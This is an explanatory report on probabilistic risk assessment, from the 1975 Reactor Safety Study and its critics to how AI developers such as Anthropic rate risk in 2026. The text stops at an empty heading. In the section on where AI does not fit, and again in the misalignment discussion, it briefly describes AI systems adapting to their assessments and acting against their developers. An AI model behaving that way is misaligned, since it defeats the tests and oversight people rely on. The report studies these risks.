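# Probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI

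## How probabilistic risk assessment works and why AI is hard to fit into it

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complex system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Analysts list the ways the system could go wrong, trace the events that would lead from each failure to damage, and estimate the probability and severity of each sequence. The nuclear and aerospace industries developed the method in the mid-twentieth century. Its first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975.

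Researchers are trying to adapt PRA to general-purpose AI (systems such as large language models that can do many kinds of task), partly because of regulation. Under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models should model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The code does not define those methods, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus on what they are.

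### Three questions

The usual starting point is a definition from two engineers, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario becomes a row in a table, with a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole table, which they wrote as a set of triplets:

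R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They also separated risk from hazard, the source of possible harm. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in the *Queen Elizabeth*, because the ship is a safeguard. Similarly, an AI model's ability to write malicious code is a hazard, and the harm that follows depends on who uses the model, against whom, and what defences they must get past. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's scores on capability tests as inputs to a risk estimate. Developers who publish only the scores have not provided that estimate.

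An older definition, which the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* page calls traditional, makes risk the product of likelihood and consequences. Summed over all the pathways considered, this product is the expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick thought the definition misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same product as one certain death, but few people would call the two alike. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that an average is not enough for a decision maker who gives extra weight to extreme losses. Expected harm is still useful for putting unlike scenarios on one scale, as long as readers can also see the table behind it.

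### Fault trees and event trees

Two kinds of diagram help analysts fill in the table. To draw a fault tree, they start from an unwanted event and work backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it, joining the causes with logic gates. With an AND gate, the event happens only if every cause below the gate occurs, while with an OR gate, any one of them is enough.

In an example with invented numbers, a chemical plant's main cooling pump sometimes stops. Emergency cooling then fails if the temperature sensor gives no signal OR if both backup pumps fail to start. Each backup pump fails 5 times in 100. If the two fail independently, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities to give 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The sensor fails with probability 0.0075. An OR gate roughly adds probabilities when they are small, so emergency cooling fails about 1 time in 100. The tree also identifies the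 smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the event, called minimal cut sets. Here they are the sensor alone and both pumps together. The sensor accounts for three quarters of the total, so an engineer with money for one repair should spend it on the sensor.

An event tree runs forward from a starting event, and the analyst asks whether each safeguard works in turn. In reactor practice, each safeguard gets its own fault tree, according to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* page. Suppose the main pump stops once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per year. The first safeguard is emergency cooling, and the second is a vent that releases pressure safely but fails 5 times in 100 when needed. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the starting event by the probability of each branch in a sequence, then adds the frequencies of the sequences that end the same way, as described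 in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

| After the main pump stops | Frequency per year | Harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | None | $0 |
| Cooling fails, vent works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.00095 | $10 million | $9,500 |
| Cooling and vent both fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 | $2 billion | $100,000 |

Harm of some kind occurs with a frequency of 0.001 per year, or once in a thousand years, and the expected harm is $109,500 a year. More than nine tenths of that comes from a sequence that occurs once in 20,000 years, which probably nobody at the plant has ever seen.

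The last multiplication is the weak point, because 0.05 has to be the probability that the vent fails *given that* emergency cooling has already failed. Suppose cooling usually fails because of a power cut, which also disables the vent half the time. The worst outcome then happens once in 2,000 years, and the expected harm passes $1 million a year, even though the equipment is the same. Engineers call this common cause failure. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves on redundant lines that are similar in design and manufacture and work in the same environment. They are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates would imply.

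According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), the operator of the Fukushima plant had estimated the frequency of core damage at about one in a million per reactor-year at full power. Its analysts had modelled each reactor separately, assumed that a reactor that lost power could draw on a neighbouring unit, and left out external events such as earthquakes. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 3 had no neighbouring unit to draw on. The problem was an assumption about the site, so better data on pumps and valves would not have exposed it.

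### Chance and ignorance

Analysts draw a risk curve to avoid reducing risk to one number. For each level of damage, the curve gives the frequency of accidents at least that bad. The chemical plant's curve shows damage of $10 million or more once in 1,000 years, and $2 billion or more once in 20,000 years. If two systems' curves cross, one system is worse for small accidents and the other for large ones. Neither is simply riskier, and any ranking of the two leaves out some of that information.

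A single curve also doesn't show how well its probabilities are known. Some uncertainty is chance variation, which specialists call aleatory, and some is lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic. More study can reduce only the epistemic kind. Paté-Cornell illustrates the difference with a die. If the die is known to be fair, each face has a probability of 1/6, but the next throw is still unpredictable. If the die may be loaded and nobody knows how, the probabilities are uncertain too.

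NRC guidance further divides lack of knowledge into three types. Parameter uncertainty is about the inputs, such as whether a pump fails 5 or 10 times in 100. Model uncertainty is about whether the diagram represents the plant correctly, and completeness uncertainty is about what the analysts left out. An event tree's branches already express chance, but the tree doesn't show when a branch is missing because of lack of knowledge.

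Kaplan and Garrick distinguished between frequency and probability. The *frequency* is how often accidents would happen if the plant ran for millions of years, and it is a fact about the plant. Because nobody has observed a plant for that long, analysts use *probability* to express their degree of belief about what the frequency would be. The result is a family of risk curves that supports statements such as "we are 90% confident that accidents this bad happen no more often than this". Kaplan and Garrick also argued that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same family of curves. That may hold for ideal reasoners, but it helps little when the evidence is thin and experts have different background beliefs.

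Three more tools come up repeatedly in work on AI:

- Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. In the Delphi method, for instance, they answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise after seeing a summary of the group's reasons.
- In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out the result, and repeats this thousands of times to find the range of possible results.
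- A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables that records how the probability of each depends on the others, so that evidence about one changes the estimates for the rest.

Monte Carlo simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through to the final estimate but adds no new data, so Touzet and colleagues seem to overrate it when they list it among the remedies for scarce data.

Critics of the 1975 reactor study had objected that any list of scenarios is incomplete, and that the dangerous ones are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row called "other" and estimating its frequency like any other, from the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. If an event occurs at random *f* times per plant-year on average, the chance of seeing none in *T* plant-years is e^(−fT). The chance of seeing no surprise in 1,000 plant-years is therefore about 1 in 22,000 if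 surprises occur once in 100 plant-years on average, but 90% if they occur once in 10,000. A clean record is strong evidence against frequent surprises but only weak evidence about rare ones, so the estimate for rare surprises stays close to the prior, the probability the analyst assigned before looking at the record.

### Where general-purpose AI does not fit

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) says that, to a traditional risk assessor, modelling modern AI resembles modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Four conditions that classical PRA relies on are doubtful for AI, though some of them never held reliably where people were involved.

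PRA works by dividing a system into components. An engineer can split a power grid into generators, lines, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers fitted to data. Human operators can't be divided into components either, but PRA includes them through human reliability analysis, in which assessors estimate the probability of a mistake on a specified task, taking account of training, procedures and the conditions expected during an accident. PRA may therefore be able to handle a system that cannot be taken apart, provided that its tasks are few and well defined. Redundancy is a harder problem, because when a developer uses one copy of a model to check another, both can share the same flaws.

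Failure records are scarce as well. This problem is partly an old one. In a draft guide for offshore drilling, the US regulator BSEE (2017) concedes that severe accidents are too rare for analysts to calibrate their models from experience, and adds that it is generally impossible to prove that a complex system's risk is below a given threshold. In classical PRA, analysts work around the shortage by estimating the probability of a rare accident from the probabilities of more common failures, for which records exist, or by borrowing data from similar equipment. Analysts of the first nuclear power plants, for example, used data from the Navy's submarine reactors. For AI, records of the more common failures are scarce too, and last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's. Touzet and colleagues note that even where AI only makes an existing crime easier, data on the crime without AI are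 often missing.

Reactors also differ from general-purpose AI in their setting. A reactor does one job at one site, and its analysts work outward in stages. A Level 1 assessment estimates how often the core is damaged, Level 2 how much radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 the effects on health and property. The NRC describes the uncertainties as relatively small at Level 1, where the protective systems are well understood, and largest at Level 3, where wind speed and direction also matter. People who assess the societal harm of AI have to work at the Level 3 end without a well-understood Level 1 to build on. General-purpose systems operate in open-ended environments, and as Jackson and colleagues observe, their failure modes are hard to specify in advance. In this respect they are closer to a human attacker, who is free to choose the target and the method, than to a reactor operator,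 who works within written procedures.

The last condition is that the system does not adapt to the test or the safeguard. A valve, for example, works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system can discover and exploit failure modes its designers never anticipated, and that its decision rules change through further training, new releases or, in advanced cases, the system's own actions. Assessors can repeat the assessment after a developer updates a model, but if a system responds to the assessment itself, a good result is no longer evidence that it will behave well later, and more tests of the same kind would not fix the problem. Wisakanto and colleagues base their argument that this can happen on the nature of the systems and do not measure how often it does.

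Human attackers have always adapted. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal access and use what they learn from the first 100 failed attempts to design the 101st. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. Risk analysts have long dealt with adaptation by modeling both sides. Paté-Cornell describes a study of the insurgency on the Philippine island of Mindanao that modeled the moves of the government and the insurgents as each responded to the other. Such a model requires some knowledge of the adversary's strategies, means and preferences, but an AI system's preferences may be in dispute. Existing methods for cyber risk do not solve this problem because, as Jackson and colleagues note, their designers assumed human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable.

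PRA can handle an operator who is opaque but works on known tasks, and an attacker who adapts but has recognisable motives. General-purpose AI puts all four conditions in doubt at once, and each technique that lets PRA account for people depends on at least one of them.

### Seven cases

Seven cases show what assessors have done in practice. The Reactor Safety Study applied PRA to the kind of system that suits it best, and people still disputed its numbers. AI developers mostly test their models for selected dangers. The PRA for AI framework, by Wisakanto and colleagues, uses broad probability bands instead of exact probabilities. A set of nine models estimates how much AI adds to the damage from cyber attacks, and several proposals try to set a limit on expected harm from AI. Assessors have studied loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, both with and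 without probabilities. The last case is a survey in which 272 experts ranked the risks of AI. Four questions apply to each case: what did the assessors assume, what did they write down, how did they rank the risks, and how far can anyone trust the numbers?

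## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and the dispute over its numbers

Before 1975, US regulators argued for the safety of nuclear power without using probabilities. They required each plant to withstand a set of severe accidents, such as a break in its largest cooling pipe, and reasoned that a strong containment building would keep radioactive material away from the public. In 1966, experts recognised that the molten core of a large reactor could break through the containment. Regulators could no longer argue that the worst accident would be harmless, so they needed a probability to show that it was very unlikely.

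The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had no usable estimate of the probability of a major reactor accident. A 1957 study had given only an upper limit on the damage, to help Congress decide how much insurance the government should provide for the industry. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an update in the 1960s produced two sets of probabilities. One implied that a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. The other ranged from one accident in 100 million reactor-years to one in 10 million billion. Regulatory staff found the second set useless, and the AEC published neither set.

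By 1971, engineers at NASA and the aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees that also suited reactors. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, traces the 1975 study's origins and later troubles to the role of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in promoting nuclear power. AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely.

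### How the team built the estimate

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the work. It took three years, involved 60 people and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had replaced the AEC as regulator by the time the team finished, so the NRC published the report, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Specialists often call it WASH-1400, after its report number.

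Rasmussen's team closely examined Surry 1, a pressurized water reactor in Virginia, and Peach Bottom 2, a boiling water reactor in Pennsylvania. The team had planned to rely on fault trees, but these worked well only for single safety systems and poorly for tracing how several systems interact during an accident. It therefore added event trees for the accident sequences and kept fault trees for the individual systems.

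One accident sequence at Surry begins with a loss of outside power, which happens about 0.2 times per reactor-year and stops the plant's normal cooling. The backup cooling then fails with a probability of 0.00015. In one case out of five, outside power stays off for more than about an hour, and the core melts. The frequency of the whole sequence is 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, or six in a million per reactor-year.

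The middle number is a conditional probability. With outside power available, the backup would fail with a probability of only 0.00004. Without it, some of the backup pumps depended on emergency diesel generators, and Surry's two reactors shared one generator that could serve only one reactor at a time. An analyst who used 0.00004 here would have underestimated the probability of this sequence by a factor of almost four.

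The team took most of the failure rates at the bottom of the trees from other industries, because a few hundred reactor-years of operation were too few to show how often most parts fail. It used records from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants, and asked specialists to adjust them for radiation and hot steam. The uncertainty range for a typical component spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and for a few components a factor of 1,000. The team used a Monte Carlo simulation to carry these ranges up through the trees. Where it lacked data on human error, it used expert judgement.

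The combined estimate for all the sequences was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The team thought this was correct to within a factor of five, so the true figure could be anywhere from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. For the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, the central estimate meant one core melt in 200 years. Most melts would do little harm outside the plant. An accident that quickly killed 1,000 or more people would happen once in a million years across all 100 reactors, which the team compared to the chance of a meteor killing that many Americans. The team left out sabotage because it had found no convincing way to estimate its probability.

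### Two pumps that fail together

The team called common cause failure the most uncertain area of the study. A small example shows how much difference it can make. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps but needs only one, and each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 of demands, or once in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a flooded room or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. Each pump still fails once in 1,000 demands. The shared causes strike with probability 0.0001, and the other failures, at 0.0009 per pump, still coincide now and then by chance:

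0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.000101

Both pumps now fail together about once in 10,000 demands, 100 times as often as before, but tests of either pump alone would give the same results. A third identical pump would hardly help if the shared causes disable all three. The system would still fail about once in 10,000 demands, whereas three independent failures would coincide only once in a billion demands.

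When the team did not know what fraction of failures was shared, which was often, they calculated a low estimate that assumed failures were independent and a high estimate that assumed some dependence. They then took the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product. For the two pumps, with complete dependence as the high estimate, this gives √(0.000001 × 0.001), or about 3 in 100,000. The calculation uses no information about what the pumps have in common, even though the result looks precise.

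### What the Lewis review praised and rejected

In 1977 the NRC asked a seven-member group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Some members had previously criticised it and others had defended it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the fault-tree and event-tree method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were sure that its error range, a factor of five, was "too small", but they declined to offer a better figure.

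The reviewers' sharpest criticism concerned the control rods that shut down a boiling water reactor. A single rod fails to insert about once in 10,000 demands. If rods fail independently, three given neighbouring rods all fail once in a trillion demands. If one rod failure in 100 makes all the other rods fail too, the three fail together once in a million demands. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two rates and got one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, which is 500 times higher, and the team had no evidence for preferring either kind of average. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". A test at a US-designed reactor in Germany had also found the whole shutdown system not working. An estimate based on this one failure was four to five times higher than the study's figure for the system.

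In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Rasmussen's team calculated how close the fire had come to melting the core, but this analysis was also poor. The last four pressure relief valves had stopped working after five and a half hours, and the team fitted a formula for random failures to that single time. The formula gave a 63% chance that the valves would fail sooner. They had actually failed because their shared supply of compressed air ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

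The team also applied its results from two reactors to 98 others without widening the error range to allow for differences between plants. Yet many boiling water reactors lacked the automatic pump shutoff that made one type of core melt ten times less likely at Peach Bottom.

Some of the errors made the study too pessimistic. Its main calculations gave almost no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry to save the reactor. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compares the group's findings with those of the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, and concludes that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most, and had more probably overstated it. There was less dispute about the width of the uncertainty range. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he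 thought Rasmussen himself agreed that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty.

The reviewers had trouble checking any of this, because the report was nearly a foot thick and they could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish. Most policymakers and members of the public read only the executive summary, which the reviewers called "a poor description" of the contents and soothing in tone. Its charts compared reactors with fires, air crashes and earthquakes by counting only deaths soon after an accident. For a one-in-a-million accident at a single reactor, the study's own figures imply fewer than ten such deaths, but 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over the next few decades. The summary gave the cancers in a separate table.

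In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. In its paper on the review, the NRC also repeated a complaint that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some cogent comments from critics.

### Did the study foresee Three Mile Island?

Safety rules in the early 1970s concentrated on large pipe breaks. Rasmussen's team found that small ones mattered more. A small break does less damage, but it happens more often, and the emergency cooling needed to cope with it was not much more reliable. These are the team's central estimates for Surry:

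| Size of break in the cooling system | Breaks per million reactor-years | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6 inches | 100 | 3 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 300 | 6 |
| ½ to 2 inches | 1,000 | 20 |

The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks, human errors and transients (routine disturbances that force a reactor to shut down) as important sources of risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

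Six months later, on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started as they should, but the operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor held too much water, and cut the flow. About half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material escaped.

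The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error. AI researchers who want to quantify risk, including those behind the nine cyber-attack models, cite this as evidence that even a flawed first estimate can give useful warning. That is fair for the ranking of causes, but the study did not predict this sequence, in particular that operators would turn down a working safety system. The human errors that mattered most in its trees were failures to carry out a required step, such as realigning the emergency cooling after its first phase. Lewis's group had warned that operators might make an accident much worse in ways that are hard to analyse, but also thought it quite likely that the study had underrated how much operators help. A 1977 near-miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had given a more specific warning. The same kind of valve had stuck open there, and the operators had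 also cut the emergency flow.

The accident is also evidence against the team's central estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, though a single accident is not conclusive. US commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of a core melt in that time. The pessimistic end of the team's range implied about a 10% chance.

The ranking mattered more to the study's reputation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, the study was becoming irrelevant until a major accident restored its standing.

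### Fifty years of practice

After Three Mile Island, analysts stopped extrapolating from two plants. Utilities commissioned studies of their own reactors in the early 1980s, and in 1988 the NRC asked the operators of every US plant to look for its weak points. Peer review also became more formal. When the NRC replaced the 1975 study with an assessment of five plants, it appointed a committee to review the second draft, and the American Nuclear Society set up another. Taylor (1990) sent both committees' reports to the commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* before the staff issued the final version.

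The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also adopted a benchmark of one core damage event in 10,000 reactor-years. It uses the figure as a guide when it judges changes to a plant, alongside older engineering rules about barriers and backup systems. It calls this mixture of probabilities and engineering judgement "risk-informed" regulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that plant studies assume that ageing does no damage, that reactor vessels cannot fail, and that workers make far fewer mistakes than experience shows.

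The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, which is at the pessimistic end of Rasmussen's range and two and a half times the NRC's benchmark. However, the three Fukushima melts had a common cause, and counting accidents instead of reactors gives one accident per 7,000 or so reactor-years. The comparison with the study's estimates is also loose, because the study covered only US water-cooled designs and Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a full containment building.

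The United States alone has had one such melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. The chance of at least one by now would be 22% if the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, and 39% if it were one in 10,000. Half a century of operation has therefore not shown whether Rasmussen's team was right to within a factor of two, but it has ruled out the AEC's figure of one accident in 100 million reactor-years, which was the most pessimistic of the figures its staff had rejected.

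### The shuttle as a contrast

NASA had helped to develop these methods, but it managed the space shuttle's risks mainly with qualitative lists of possible failures. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at the agency how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. He reported in an appendix to the official inquiry that working engineers said about 1 in 100 and managers said about 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in more than 270 years of daily launches.

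The flight record could not show which group was right, because even if the engineers were correct, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still 79%. Feynman cited more useful evidence, a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Even with generous allowance for better technology and more careful inspection, it is hard to justify reducing that rate to 1 in 100,000.

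Rasmussen's error range was too narrow, but critics could find and attack the control-rod calculation. The NASA managers' figure was not based on a comparable model, so nobody could identify the step where it went wrong. NASA took up PRA after the Challenger accident, and in the shuttle programme's last years its analysts put the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 90 per flight. The final record was two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

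### What carries over to AI

The study was most useful as a list of weak points. At Surry, for example, two valves in series kept high-pressure water out of a low-pressure cooling system. If one failed open, nobody would notice, and failure of the second would release radioactive material outside the containment. The team calculated that a monthly test would make this accident about 20 times less likely. By 1978, operators of the affected reactors had dealt with the problem. The fix was worth making whether the true frequency of core melts was one in 20,000 or one in 4,000. An AI developer could likewise use a risk model to find weak points without trusting its estimate of total risk.

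Lewis and colleagues also wrote that where data are inadequate, analysts can still map the sequences that lead to an accident. They said analysts should state the limits of what they know and give upper and lower bounds, "without pressure to quantify" what nobody can quantify. This advice suits AI better than it suited reactors. For much of AI risk, an honest assessment may not be able to do more at present.

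Rasmussen's team could use physics to defend their list of reactor accidents. They knew where all the significant radioactive material was and that a large release required the fuel to melt, so they could work backward from that event. General-purpose AI has no single event that must precede every serious harm, so its assessors cannot limit their lists in this way.

An AI model may also be obsolete before its first review is finished, whereas engineers have had five decades to correct the analysis of Surry 1 and Peach Bottom 2, which are still running. Nuclear regulators also never relied on probabilities alone, because the containment building was there whether or not the estimates were right. Touzet and colleagues found a similar mixture of fixed guarantees and probabilities in all five industries they surveyed, from aviation to finance. They argue that AI needs both, but add that strong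 guarantees are hard to give because current models are opaque.

Finally, the team could leave out sabotage and still produce a useful study, because equipment failures and honest mistakes made up much of the risk at a power plant. Deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of general-purpose AI, so an assessor who excluded it would miss a large part of the risk.

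## How AI developers assess risk now: selected tests and unstated assumptions

Rasmussen's team began with the release of radioactive material and worked backward to its causes, whereas AI developers usually begin with what a model can do. They choose a few dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and test each new model for the abilities those dangers would require. They then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safeguards, and decide whether to release the model and with what protections. Many developers describe this procedure in a published framework and report each model's results in a document called a system card.

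Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined levels of capability, attached safeguards to each, and promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it moved away from fixed levels. It now relies more on written arguments that the risk is low, which it publishes in periodic risk reports.

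### One danger, from test to release

One danger covered by Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this danger only in AI research. It argues that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers, which is a reason to test it first. It also says that AI research is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields, but that is not evidence that the other fields are less dangerous. This is a mild case of selective testing, which means testing for a chosen set of dangers without showing that the set covers the important ones.

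The tests soon became too easy. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this rating. Anthropic conceded that month that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in ability, and it had become less confident, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

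The next step is to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, which Anthropic defines partly by whether its models could replace all its research staff. In July 2026 it judged that its new model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to doing so. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

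Developers sometimes hold models back. Anthropic decided not to release the internal model it calls Model 2, and Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep pace. Such caution can be sensible without a probability estimate, but without one, outsiders cannot check how much risk the company would have accepted.

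### Words in place of probabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and has much of the structure of a PRA. It covers automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. For misalignment, Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that the company divides the expected harm from each type of misalignment into three factors:

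expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Analysts could put numbers into this formula, but Anthropic uses "unlikely", "low" or "somewhat likely" in its eight main claims, even though it describes the reports on its policy page as documents that "quantify risk". Multiplying such terms widens the differences between readers' interpretations. If one reader takes "low" to mean 1 in 10 and another takes it to mean 1 in 100, the first will put the product of two low factors at 1 in 100 and the second at 1 in 10,000.

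Readers also cannot tell how far apart two ratings are. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, changing the risk rating from "low" to "very low". In July it rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new alignment problems. Any error in the Fable 5 rating therefore carried over to Opus 5. Three weeks later Anthropic raised its general estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In the system card for its next pair of models, it attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents during testing.

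One of the eight claims is that the list of pathways is sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees, because preparing for eight known threats does not show that a developer would cope with one it did not foresee. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the report's three dangers do not include cyber attack. A verbal claim that the list is long enough is no substitute for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row.

### Grades for the frameworks

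*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that other developers also leave out probabilities. It graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four equally weighted headings. Companies could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion. Two researchers did the first round of scoring, two others reviewed it, and the team published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

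Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median company 18%, and Cohere the lowest at 8%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%.

| Heading | Median | Best company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
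| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The combined figure of 28% for risk analysis is probably too low. It is the same as OpenAI's own score, even though the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, against OpenAI's 10%, on the risk analysis criterion of stating how secure a model must be. The table may therefore understate how much the industry knows about analysing risk.

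Large gaps remain. None of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, and none defined the risk it would tolerate as probability multiplied by severity. OpenAI stated how many deaths or how much financial damage would count as severe harm, but not what probability of such harm it would accept. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of some harms from "Low" to "Very High", but did not tie the ratings to scenarios. Only Meta and xAI described concrete scenarios or the steps leading to harm. No company scored above 10% for a process to discover new kinds of danger, and none set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attackers trying to bypass them.

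These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could score well while ignoring its own promises, and a vague framework would score badly even if the company was careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised to share test results. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, where the researchers work, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy and does not reflect the February 2026 rewrite.

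More recently, seven specialists graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. They gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. The institute found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", independent audits and clear authority to decide. It advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

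A numerical threshold would not be enough by itself. xAI had set one for the misuse it wanted to prevent, but the institute found no procedure at the company linking a threshold breach to a deployment decision. The institute keeps individual judges' grades confidential and lets each judge choose how to weigh the evidence, so outsiders can check the evidence but cannot reproduce the grades.

### What the six usual methods can show

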